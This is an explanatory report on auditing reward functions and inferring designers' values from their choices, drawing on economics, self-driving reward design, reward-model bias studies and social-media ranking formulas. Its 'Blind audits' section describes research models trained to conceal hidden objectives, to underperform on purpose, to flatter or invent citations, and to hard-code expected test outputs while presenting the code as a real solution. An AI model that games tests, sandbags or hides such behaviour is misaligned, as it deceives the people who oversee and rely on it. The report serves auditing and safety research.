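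They estimate that the planners gave up as much as 0.89 percent in aggregate income gains for an extra percentage point of support. The figure falls to 0.14 percent if they use the cost forecasts from 2022 instead of those from 2008. Both calculations use the same stations, so changing the assumed costs alone changes the inferred priority by a factor of about six. An auditor faces the same problem if a company's forecasts at the time differed from what later happened.

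### Measuring effects before inferring weights

An organization may favour a group because it values that group more, or because the group gains more from its help. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, separate these explanations for PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997. It paid poor households about $20 a month on average, on condition that they kept up regular doctor's visits or school attendance. Officials ranked households by a poverty score, which the study models as

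priority = weight on the household × (value of the programme's effects on it + a constant)

plus a random error. The constant is the value of paying a household regardless of the effects.

The effects came from an experiment in which 320 of 506 villages were randomly chosen to join in 1998, while the others had to wait until 2000. The researchers estimated how much each type of household gained in consumption, children's health and school attendance, then looked for the weights that best explained the ranking of 6,642 households.

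Indigenous households ranked 47 percent higher, other things being equal, but this does not by itself show favouritism, because they also gained considerably more from the payments. On the study's scale, a programme that weighted all households equally would have ranked them more than four times as high. The actual ranking fitted a weight 11.7 percent lower than that of other households. The later version, *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), says more cautiously that the programme did not give indigenous households a higher weight and, if anything, gave them a lower one.

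The same mistake is easy to make with a reward function. Suppose a robot loses 10 points for crossing a flowerbed and 5 for crossing a lawn. The larger penalty doesn't establish that the engineers care more about flowers, because the two crossings may do different amounts of damage. If a crossing destroys five plants in a flowerbed but one square metre of lawn, the reward deducts 2 points per plant and 5 per square metre. Whether those rates favour flowers depends on how bad each kind of damage is, so an auditor has to measure the damage before drawing any conclusion about the engineers' values.

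The PROGRESA model includes three outcomes, and the method assumes that any others had no value under the policy. An auditor who left noise out of a model of a delivery company's decisions would likewise be assuming that the company did not value quiet, even if it had spent heavily on silent motors, and should not report that assumption as a finding.

Even when an analysis includes an outcome, its estimate of how much the designer values that outcome may be too imprecise to show whether the value is positive or negative. In the 2022 version, the best estimate implied that the government placed a negative value on preventing a day of childhood illness, equal to 8 percent of a day's consumption, but the 95 percent confidence interval also included small positive values. An auditor who published only the best estimate would have accused the government of wanting children to be ill without enough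 evidence.

The programme's designers also probably did not know exactly who would gain most, since it began in 1997 and the survey that measured its effects ended in November 1999. Björkegren and colleagues present their method as a way to audit the values consistent with a policy, and note that officials with mistaken beliefs could use the results to correct the policy. A company that learns of an unexpected harm from an audit could likewise correct its reward function.

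### Values or beliefs

Taxes show more clearly how beliefs affect inferred weights. Economists define inverse-optimum weights as the weights on people at different incomes that would make an existing tax system the best one available. *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) estimated them from all US income tax returns for 2012.

The calculation starts with what it costs the government to make someone a dollar better off. A $1 tax cut for high earners costs about $0.65, because they respond by earning more and paying tax on it. An extra $1 for low earners through a tax credit costs about $1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to receive more credit. Taking $1 from low earners would free about $1.15, enough to give high earners about $1.77. A government that considers the current system optimal must therefore value a poor person's dollar about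 1.77 times as much as a rich person's. Hendren puts this ratio roughly between 1.5 and 2.

Hendren mainly uses these weights to measure economic efficiency, which does not require anyone in Congress to hold them. Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, ask whether the weights reveal society's values and find this much less clear. The weights depend on the elasticity of taxable income, roughly the percentage by which people's reported income rises when they keep 1 percent more of each additional dollar. Inferring values requires knowing the elasticity that voters or politicians believed in, which nobody observes directly.

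With a conventional elasticity of 0.3, US tax policy in 1990, 2000 and 2010 implied a weight above 0.6 on the top 1 percent of earners, where the average person has a weight of 1. Doubling the elasticity to 0.6 still left the top weight above 0.4 in 2010. Economists usually assume a weight close to zero. Lockwood and Weinzierl conclude that at least one of three assumptions must be wrong: that tax policy reflects the public's values, that the public's beliefs about the cost of taxation are conventional, and that the public gives very little weight to the highest earners.

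The weights also changed sharply around the tax reform of 1986, which cut the top rate on earned income from 50 to 28 percent. The tax rates are consistent with either of two explanations: society may have come to value high earners more, or its values may have stayed the same and the reform may have put them into effect. In surveys, a substantial majority of Americans said that high earners should pay more, which suggests that policy did not reflect their values. But Lockwood and Weinzierl found that such answers may depend on what information people receive first.

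For the delivery company, the relevant belief might be about how often robots would cross flowerbeds. Engineers who expected one crossing a year could reasonably have left out a penalty that they would have insisted on if they had expected a thousand. Their forecasts and test results would help an auditor tell whether they misjudged the frequency or were indifferent to the damage.

### Oversight or indifference

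The best evidence about a company's priorities often comes from what it does after somebody reports the exploit. Before then, the penalty may be missing because the designers overlooked the harm. Once the people responsible know about the harm, keeping the reward unchanged is a new decision, and the choice inequality applies to it.

Suppose the company confirms that its robots ruin 500 flowerbeds a year. An engineer estimates that adding a penalty to the reward would prevent this, but would cost $20,000 a year in retraining and slower deliveries. If the company understands this and leaves the reward unchanged for a year, it is acting as if a flowerbed is worth at most $40. If the penalty would have cost only $500, the limit is $1, which is hard to reconcile with real concern for flowerbeds. If it would have cost $2 million, the limit is $4,000, and even a company that cared a lot about flowerbeds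 might have made the same decision.

The cost of the repair therefore matters as much as the decision not to make it. The auditor should include the cost of measuring the harm, which may be most of the total if the robots need new sensors. The auditor should also use the costs and benefits the company expected at the time, and check for cheaper remedies. A company that couldn't detect flowerbeds might still have barred its robots from the park, in which case the missing penalty is poor evidence that it was indifferent to the flowers.

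An auditor must also establish who knew about the problem. A complaint that never left the customer service desk shows little about the engineers' priorities, although it may show something about how the company handles complaints. Dated test logs, bug reports and replies are more useful than a general statement that the company was aware of the problem. Internal documents have provided this kind of evidence in some of the company cases that became public.

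A designer can choose to remain ignorant of a harm. If residents complain about damaged gardens and the company refuses to run a $200 test, the refusal is evidence that the company has little concern for the damage. It would be much weaker evidence if nobody had given the company a reason to run the test, since a company can't check for every conceivable harm.

A quick repair is evidence against indifference to the harm, but the company's motive may be to avoid a fine or bad publicity. A repair made before any outside pressure is stronger evidence. Even then, the auditor learns only that the company valued the repair's total benefits, including those to its reputation, at more than the repair cost.

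### Decisions with several authors

A company's reward function may be the outcome of a disagreement between people with different priorities, rather than a reflection of one set of weights. For example, an engineer may propose a flowerbed penalty, a product manager may reject it to meet a delivery target, and a lawyer may insist on a different penalty because of an old legal claim.

A group can make contradictory choices even when every member is consistent. Suppose three managers vote on whether to add a penalty, ban robots from the park or do nothing. The first ranks the options in that order. The second prefers the ban, then doing nothing, then the penalty. The third prefers doing nothing, then the penalty, then the ban. In pairwise votes, the penalty beats the ban, the ban beats doing nothing, and doing nothing beats the penalty, each by two votes to one. The group's choices would fail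 a test for consistent preferences, and the option the company adopted might depend only on the order of the votes.

In *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992) analysed decisions by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on cancer-causing pesticides between 1975 and 1989. They found that the EPA balanced risks against benefits, but that interest groups also influenced its decisions. Weights inferred from those decisions would therefore partly reflect the groups' influence.

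Legal limits can also change the weights. In *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, Van Houtven and Cropper studied EPA decisions under three laws. Two required the agency to balance costs and benefits, and the third prohibited it. The implied value of avoiding a case of cancer varied widely, and a 1987 court ruling limited the balancing. An observer who knew only the decisions might have concluded that officials had changed how much they valued preventing cancer.

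There is also historical evidence about the freeways that McFadden studied statistically. In *The Road to Humanomics*, Carret (2026) argues that a single benevolent planner is a poor description of how postwar America built its urban highways, and examines the motives of the people involved instead. Many promoters had objectionable ideas about how cities should be ordered, while opponents often acted out of admirable concerns. Fitting one set of weights to the finished routes would treat all these people as a single planner.

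Lockwood and Weinzierl defend inferred weights against a similar objection. Even if no single person chose the tax system, the weights describe what a decision-maker would have to value to choose it, which gives critics something specific to dispute. That is often enough for a regulator. The town can require the delivery company to treat a flowerbed as worth 30 minutes of delay without proving how much anyone at the company valued flowers. Accusing a particular engineer of knowingly accepting the damage requires evidence about that engineer, such as a message rejecting the penalty. The company's files might instead show that the engineer had asked for one.

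## Inspecting the reward function itself

An auditor who has the delivery robot's reward function can describe a trip through a pond, calculate its score and compare that with the score for going around, without waiting for the robot to encounter a pond. The robot's map, habits and training algorithm have no effect on the result. The code also has separate lines for penalties that the auditor could not distinguish using a log of deliveries, such as those for crossing flowerbeds and for crowding pedestrians.

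### Eight checks for a hand-written reward

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight checks that anyone can apply to a written reward function. They tried the checks on 19 papers about training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning and examined 10 in detail, usually with help from the people who wrote them.

| Check | What it looks for |
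|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving instead of its results |
| Preference order | A drive that people agree is worse but that scores higher |
| Indifference point | A greater tolerance for risk than people accept |
| Learnable loophole | Bad behaviour in trained agents that the reward encourages |
| Missing attribute | An outcome that matters but has no term |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome |
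| Trial-and-error design | Weights that designers tuned until the agent behaved well |
| Incomplete description | Gaps in the account of the reward, discounting, time steps or rules for ending a drive |

Failing any of the first four checks shows that the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning. A missing attribute falls in the second group, which is reasonable because an agent may have nothing to gain from the harm that its reward omits. Redundant attributes matter to an auditor because several terms may penalize the same harm. For example, a crash might lose points both as a collision and as a repair bill, so the auditor should add the two penalties together before judging whether the total is too small.

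### A crash or a parked car

Knox and colleagues checked the preference order by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher score.

One of the seven comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. This reward adds 1 point for each metre of progress and deducts at most 0.00002 points for damage to the car, as much as the car earns by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. On a 1-kilometre route, crashing halfway earns 501 points and staying parked earns none. Another reward deducts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, but a car travelling at 60 km/h earns 60 points every tenth of a second, so it makes up the loss in a sixth of a second.

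A crash also ends the drive, so the car loses any reward it would have earned on the rest of the route. Halfway along the CARLA route, that loss is up to 500 points, which deters crashes much as a penalty would. Ten metres from the destination, it is only 10. Someone who watched the trained cars could mistake the lost reward for a large crash penalty. An auditor who read only the penalty term would underestimate how strongly the reward discourages crashes for most of the trip.

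The auditor therefore needs the rules for ending a drive as well as the reward formula. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time steps and ending rules. Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the other nine papers' authors.

### How many crashes a reward accepts

The indifference point is the success rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same average reward. If G is the total reward for an outcome and p is the share of drives that succeed, then

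G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

which rearranges to

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

Suppose that staying parked scores 0, a successful 10-kilometre trip scores 100 and a crash halfway scores −50. Then p = 50/150 = 1/3, or one successful trip for every two crashes. Each crash ends a drive that covered half the route, so the distance per crash is

(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length = (0.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 10 km

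Under this reward, a car that crashes once every 10 kilometres scores the same as one that never moves, and any safer car scores higher by driving than by staying still.

The formula also gives the penalty that a safety standard would require. If a regulator accepts one crash per million kilometres, the car can crash at most once in about 100,000 trips. A crash would have to score about −10 million, so the −50 in the example is too small by a factor of about 200,000. Here the auditor applies the choice inequality in reverse, starting from a known penalty and calculating which choices it supports.

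Only two of the nine rewards scored a parked car above a crash. The one for driving through crowds had an indifference point of 1.02 kilometres per crash, and the one for crossing an intersection had an indifference point of 0.11 kilometres per crash. Even the strictest of the nine would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimate for legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17.

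The estimates are rough, but the problems with them don't come close to explaining a gap of 2,000 times. Knox and colleagues had to assume the length of several routes, and they calculated the drunk-driving figure by multiplying the crash rate of teenage drivers by 37. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. The appendix also mistakenly gives the score for a crash in the crowd-driving case as −515.71, which omits the effect of the car's speed, but the published 1.02 kilometres matches the correct score of about −2,342.

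Designers might defend a small crash penalty because an untrained agent facing a large one may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better driver, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value during training. An auditor who sees only an early version of a reward function like this might report a fault that the engineers later corrected, so it makes sense to ask for every version and the dates each was in use.

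### How the weights were chosen

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. This probably explains why the review found no catastrophic loopholes in the trained cars, since the designers would have noticed and removed them. But they tuned each reward for one learning algorithm and a limited amount of training, so a longer final run or a new setting could produce exploits they never saw.

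At least 13 of the 19 papers also rewarded particular ways of driving. One penalized lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Another rewarded cars in a racing game for staying near the centre of the track, and acknowledged that this kept them off the best racing line.

Even a term that measures results can have a flaw that is hard to spot by reading it. Suppose a reward measures progress as the share of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway then scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before leaving. Most passengers would much prefer the second taxi. Someone reading the phrase "progress to the destination" could easily miss this problem, but calculating the scores makes it obvious.

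Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money. Some penalties would then be easier to check against an outside standard, such as the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million for preventing one death. The town's 30-minute rule provides a similar standard for flowerbeds.

### Comparing two reward functions

An auditor may want to know whether a company's new reward function differs from the old one, or from a regulator's model reward function. Comparing their reward values directly can mislead, because potential shaping changes the values without changing which policies are best.

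Another approach is to train an agent on each reward and compare the results. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this takes a lot of computation and can mislead. Failed training makes a good reward look bad, and a bad reward can look good if its faults concern options the agent never needed. For example, if people rank three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst but the reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent will correctly choose A. If A later becomes unavailable, it will choose C, the worst outcome.

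Their alternative, EPIC, compares the rewards without training anything. It first removes the effect of potential shaping, then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of situations. The distance between them is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect disagreement.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also remove redistribution, the other change that leaves the ranking of policies intact. A common version of their method has three steps:

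1. Replace the reward for each action with the average of R − V(s) + γV(s′) over its possible results. V(s) is the total reward expected from state s onwards under a fixed policy. Any policy will do.
2. Divide all the adjusted rewards by their overall size, so that doubling every weight makes no difference.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of numbers. Halving it gives a scale from 0 to 1.

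Suppose the robot can cross a flowerbed or lose 4 points by taking the path. Reward A deducts 3 points when the robot enters the bed. Reward B adds 2 points on entry and deducts 5 on exit. The fixed policy is to take the path, so V is −4 at the start under both rewards. Inside the bed, V is 0 under A and −5 under B. The adjusted reward for entering the bed is −3 + 4 + 0 = 1 under A and 2 + 4 − 5 = 1 under B. All the other adjusted rewards are zero, so the distance between A and B is zero, as it should be.

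Reward C has no flowerbed penalty. Its adjusted reward for entering the bed is 4, but the second step scales this down to 1, so the distance between A and C is also zero. A distance of zero is correct for a world with one flowerbed, where crossing is best under both rewards, but it would hide the missing penalty. If the auditor adds a second bed where the path loses only 2 points, the adjusted rewards become 1 and −1 under A, and 4 and 2 under C, and the distance rises to about 0.58. As with observed behaviour, the quality of the test depends on the range of situations it covers, but here the auditor can add a situation by calculation, without running another delivery.

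By the formula above, unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, and rewards 0.5 apart still have something in common. Skalse and Abate, however, describe rewards 0.5 apart as roughly unrelated.

In a test on 49,152 pairs of random rewards, the STARC distance correlated at 0.86 with the loss from optimizing the wrong reward, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. It was less precise on a simulated robot arm, where the researchers had to estimate the distance from samples. On a scale from 0 to 2, a shaped copy of the true reward came out at 0.90 when it should have been at 0, and a random reward came out at 1.38. The estimates ranked the two rewards correctly, but an auditor who saw only the 0.90 might have reported a serious difference between two equivalent rewards.

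A small distance can also hide a rare harm. The reward in the earlier example, which omitted a large penalty for a harm in 1 percent of answers, had a correlation of 0.96 with the true reward, so its EPIC distance was only 0.14. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss from such an error, but the limit guarantees almost nothing at this distance. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is more than 200 times the typical reward for one step, while an agent that earned the typical reward at every step would collect only 100 times that amount.

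According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), EPIC evaluates learned reward functions in situations unlike their training data, where the functions' scores are inaccurate.

### Scoring every possible word

An auditor can inspect a reward model, which has no written terms, by giving it any text and reading the score. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

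The results differed greatly, even between two models from the same developer. One gave its top scores to words such as "love" and "wonder" and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The other gave "freedom" its top score and most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. It also gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score, below "jihadists". The researchers think this happened because words for minority groups appear often in the unsafe answers that people reject.

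That is an unwanted penalty, which an exhaustive search finds easily because the penalized answers are at the bottom of the list. A missing penalty is harder to find because an auditor would have to look up harmful answers and check whether any have middling scores, as they might in the model that reserved its lowest scores for code. The search also covers only one-word answers to a few questions, whereas a real answer may contain hundreds of words.

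Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, and reward models built on the same language model tended to agree. Both findings suggest that a reward model inherits some of its preferences from the language model it was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) followed this up with controlled training experiments. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models that agree and placing more trust in the larger groups. Inherited preferences weaken this suggestion, because the models in a large group could agree because they were built on the same language model.

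### Finding biases automatically

Researchers have known for years that reward models tend to favour long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, flattery and overconfidence persist. They also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and towards answers in a particular position. They reduced the biases they targeted by adjusting the reward models' internal activity, without making the models' judgements worse overall.

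*RewardExplainer* (2026) automates the search. It takes pairs of answers that a reward model has scored, proposes explanations for the scores, and tests each explanation by rewriting the answers. It identified six likely biases from 50 pairs, including preferences for prestigious language and for numerical statements of uncertainty. Retraining on data designed to counter such biases improved three reward models on two tests of resistance to superficial cues.

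The retraining results suggest that the explanations are at least partly right. But like the IR3 scorecard, the method will miss harms that don't affect the reward model's score. To find those, the auditor still has to add each harm to otherwise good answers and see whether the score falls.

The size of the drop in score also matters. Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring of two answers with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference in score. Suppose an invented quotation lowers the score by 0.2 and a confident tone raises it by 0.5. The reward model then predicts that people will choose a confident answer with an invented quotation over a plain, honest one 57 percent of the time. The penalty is too small to stop a language model from inventing quotations to sound confident.

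Indifference points can be calculated here as well. If a correct answer scores 2 on average, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0, then p is again 1/3, so a language model would gain by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above 1/3. For medical questions, an auditor might want it to guess only when it is at least 95 percent sure, which would require wrong answers to score −38.

### Reading the preference data

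An auditor who can see the human judgements behind a reward model may be able to tell where a penalty went missing. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses such judgements into a short list of written principles, then has an AI annotator apply them to see how well they explain people's choices. *What's in my human feedback?* (2025), by Movva, Milli and colleagues, also aims to describe preference data in terms people can interpret, and *From Weights to Words* (2026) has a similar aim for preference models.

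*UNMASK* (2026) searches for shortcuts that separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones. On RewardBench 2, a public set of comparisons, it rediscovered several known biases without being told to look for them. In the safety questions, the odds that an answer was the preferred one were 161 times higher if it was an apologetic refusal. In the mathematics questions, a teacherly opening predicted the preferred answer better than correctness did. A reward model trained on similar data could learn to reward the apology or the teacherly opening, and an auditor could warn the company before it trained anything.

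The judgements themselves may be unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets and found that people's inconsistency was systematic. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. For those prompts, whether the reward function penalizes a response could depend on whom the company hired and how it filtered their answers, so neither a penalty nor its absence shows that the company made a considered decision.

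### Blind audits

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors can identify a model's hidden objective without being told what it is. They trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four teams of human auditors identified the objective. In a different exercise, auditors who could only send prompts and read answers failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

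Such exercises are hard to repeat because the auditors know the answer once they finish. AuditBench replaces the auditors with an AI agent that investigates 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or inventing citations, and has been trained in a way that discourages it from disclosing that behaviour. The agent can submit ten guesses at the end and succeeds if any of them is right.

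The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts using only ordinary conversation. Its success rate rose to 58 percent with its best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped less, and they made results slightly worse on average on the models with the strongest training against confession.

One of the hidden behaviours is an exploit. When a programming problem is impossible, the model writes code that returns the expected test results and presents it as a real solution. A tool that reads the model's internal activity gave the agents a useful clue by pointing to the format of competitive programming problems, but they then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. An auditor with a complete reward function could likewise have the evidence and never think of the right question.

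These results don't measure how much inspecting the reward function would help. Sheshadri and colleagues created the hidden behaviours by having models imitate examples or learn from documents about them, so there is no training reward to inspect. A more direct test would be to give one team a reward function with a penalty removed, give another team only the agent trained on it, and compare how often each identifies the missing penalty.

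### Effects that are hard to foresee

Reading a reward function does not reveal everything it will lead an agent to do, because the effect also depends on the agent's surroundings and abilities. OpenAI knew how CoastRunners awarded points before its boat found the lagoon, and few people reading Pan and colleagues' average-speed reward would have predicted that the agent would block a ramp.

Observed exploits are therefore still useful to an auditor who has the code, because they suggest which cases to examine. Knox and colleagues recommend taking a recorded exploit, changing it as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, and scoring both versions with the reward function. This check doesn't require inferring any weights. If the exploit scores higher, the reward probably encourages it. If it scores lower, the auditor should look for another cause, such as a gap in the training situations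 or a habit from earlier training.

### What outside assessors can see

Few outsiders have had this kind of access. When Christian and colleagues studied ten reward models in 2025, no major AI company or nonprofit laboratory had openly released one, so all ten came from smaller developers and academic groups.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months with limited access. They will study four questions, including whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, including how well they detect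 reward hacking.

It is not clear whether any of these assessors are allowed to read reward code or query a reward model. TMTPost's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*, a short Chinese news item, reports that they may consult internal models, source code and training data. That could include hand-written rewards and human comparisons, but the item doesn't mention rewards. Many safety researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot does not meet Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

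METR's employee-like access at Anthropic sounds broader, but it doesn't establish that METR could inspect the reward function, because a company may keep its most sensitive training code from many of its own employees.

Apollo could answer part of its question about incentives without seeing a reward, by checking whether subversion becomes more common from one checkpoint to the next. But finding out whether the reward penalizes subversion that the model never attempted requires scoring an example of it. A company that won't release its reward model could let assessors submit texts and receive only the scores. That would be enough for them to add harms to answers and calculate indifference points. The assessors would also need to score some answers from the training logs and compare the results with the recorded rewards, to confirm that they were testing the reward model used in training.

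## Deployed systems whose objectives became known

Outsiders have sometimes guessed at the objective of a system that millions of people use, and later seen part of the real one. Five such cases provide a rough test of inference from behaviour, though the outsiders didn't use IRL or any other formal method. The cases are also a poor sample. Four became public because something had gone wrong, and in the fifth, X chose what to publish. Wrong guesses about companies that never disclose anything stay uncorrected, so these cases probably make outside inference look more reliable than it is.

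### Facebook's emoji reactions

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends. Publishers and politicians soon noticed that angry, divisive posts were doing well and inferred, in effect, that the ranking formula favoured anger. Jonah Peretti, then chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about this that year. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had moved towards negative posts because of the change.

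Internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed in 2021 made it possible to check what the company's ranking formula rewarded. In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that the formula gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment. According to The Washington Post, emoji reactions, including the angry face, began counting as five likes in 2017. Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company cut the weight of the angry reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020.

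The outsiders were right that anger raised a post's score, but Facebook had not singled it out, since a heart earned the same 5 points. The formula had no separate bonus for anger that an auditor could have recommended deleting. Facebook had to separate the angry face from the other reactions before it could give it a weight of its own.

The Post also reported that after the final cut, users saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook didn't fall. Keeping the old weight had therefore gained the company little or nothing. Because employees had expected engagement to fall, the old weight is weaker evidence of indifference to the harm than this outcome suggests, and the choice inequality shouldn't be taken literally as showing that Facebook put almost no value on avoiding it.

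### Twitter's formula in 2023

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* describes an audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm that researchers ran in February 2023 without the company's help. They collected the first 10 tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the first 10 from a chronological feed. The users then rated both sets in random order. The algorithm's selection contained more hostility towards political opponents and left users feeling worse about them, and users did not prefer the political tweets it had picked. This is what one would expect from a formula that rewards engagement and gives little weight to what users say they want.

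Twitter published part of its ranking code at the end of the following month. For each tweet, a neural network predicts how likely a particular user is to take various actions, and the formula combines the predictions:

score = Σ weight × predicted probability of the action

In the early April 2023 version of Twitter's algorithm, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report −369. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it let users improve their feeds by marking what they didn't want.

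The code confirmed that engagement dominated the formula. An auditor who had also concluded from the hostile tweets that nothing deterred unwelcome content would have been wrong, because the penalty for an expected report was by far the largest number in the formula. But the formula penalized only expected complaints. A tweet that made someone think worse of the other party lost no points if that person was happy to read and answer it. In the terms of Pan and colleagues, Twitter was using a different measure for the concept it cared about.

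It is unclear how much the code proves. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called the release highly redacted and incomplete, though he saw no sign that the published parts were inauthentic. Twitter also changed the weights file within days.

### X's code releases in 2026

X, formerly Twitter, published new code in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the company had removed all its hand-engineered features and used a model based on Grok, its AI system, to determine relevance. Researchers told Engadget that this release was of little use for understanding the platform (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). A second release, in May, included a version that outsiders could run, but according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*, it lacked the numerical weights.

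In August, X released the parameters that weight different signals in its ranking algorithm, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X keeps updating the repository, x-algorithm. The August figures below come from a copy of the table in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), by the agency Foreground Digital. The December figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who reads each release with Claude's help.

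| | August | Early December |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |
| "Not interested" relative to a like | 86 times | 79 times |
| Report relative to a like | 468 times | 331 times |

The penalty for "not interested" rose by 29 percent but fell by 9 percent relative to the weight on a like. Whether X became stricter about unwanted posts therefore depends on which other weight the penalty is compared with. Mick lists four successive increases between August and December, so anyone inferring the weights from feeds collected over the autumn would also have been averaging over several formulas.

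### One report and 468 likes

The formula uses the probability that the person about to see a post will like it or report it, rather than the number of likes or reports the post has received. After the August release, many people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly announced that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains the mistake, as does a long comment that X has added to the code.

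Suppose the model predicts that a viewer has a 5 percent chance of liking a post and a 1 percent chance of replying. With the August weights, these add 0.025 and 0.05 points, or 0.075 in total. A predicted report probability of 0.032 percent, about 1 in 3,100, would cancel both. Reports from strangers affect this viewer's feed only if they change the model's prediction or trigger one of X's separate safety systems, so the formula doesn't deduct 2,340 points when ten strangers report the post.

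The ratio of 468 is still the trade-off between the two predicted probabilities for one viewer, so it describes the ranking's as-if reward. It is a much worse guide to how bad X's engineers think a report is. According to the code's comments, the weights also reflect how often people take each action, because a rare action needs a large weight to affect the score at all. According to Twitter's notes on the 2023 code, the engineers originally set the weights so that each prediction contributed about equally on average, and later adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics. Under the original rule, a report would have had a huge weight because reports are rare.

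Raising a reward can also weaken a penalty that stays the same. X adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 for original posts when the author and viewer follow each other. In the example, this raises the post's positive points from 0.075 to 0.225. The report penalty is still 234, but it now takes a report probability of about 1 in 1,040 to cancel those points, three times the probability needed without the added weight.

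### Replies and ragebait

The best match between an outside inference and a later admission also concerns X. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) draws on data from 715 American users who installed a browser extension in September and October 2024. The extension recorded both their algorithmic feed and the feed of accounts they followed. The users also completed a survey of their values, which the researchers scored on a standard scale of 19 values, including humility and hedonism.

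Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) found that posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach their algorithmic feed on X than posts that matched them. Among the posts people interacted with, the clash appeared mainly in those they replied to. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of interactions, but the researchers inferred that the algorithm learned disproportionately from them, so when people argued with posts that annoyed them, X showed them more.

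Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that this was no longer true. But he agreed that predicting replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait, and said the company had known about it, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). So the researchers seem to have found the right mechanism without seeing any code. X hasn't published its 2024 weights, so Bier's remark can't be checked against them, but replies counted for far more than likes in both the 2023 and the 2026 formulas. His admission that the company knew is also evidence about whether X overlooked the ragebait or was indifferent to it, which the researchers' data could not have settled.

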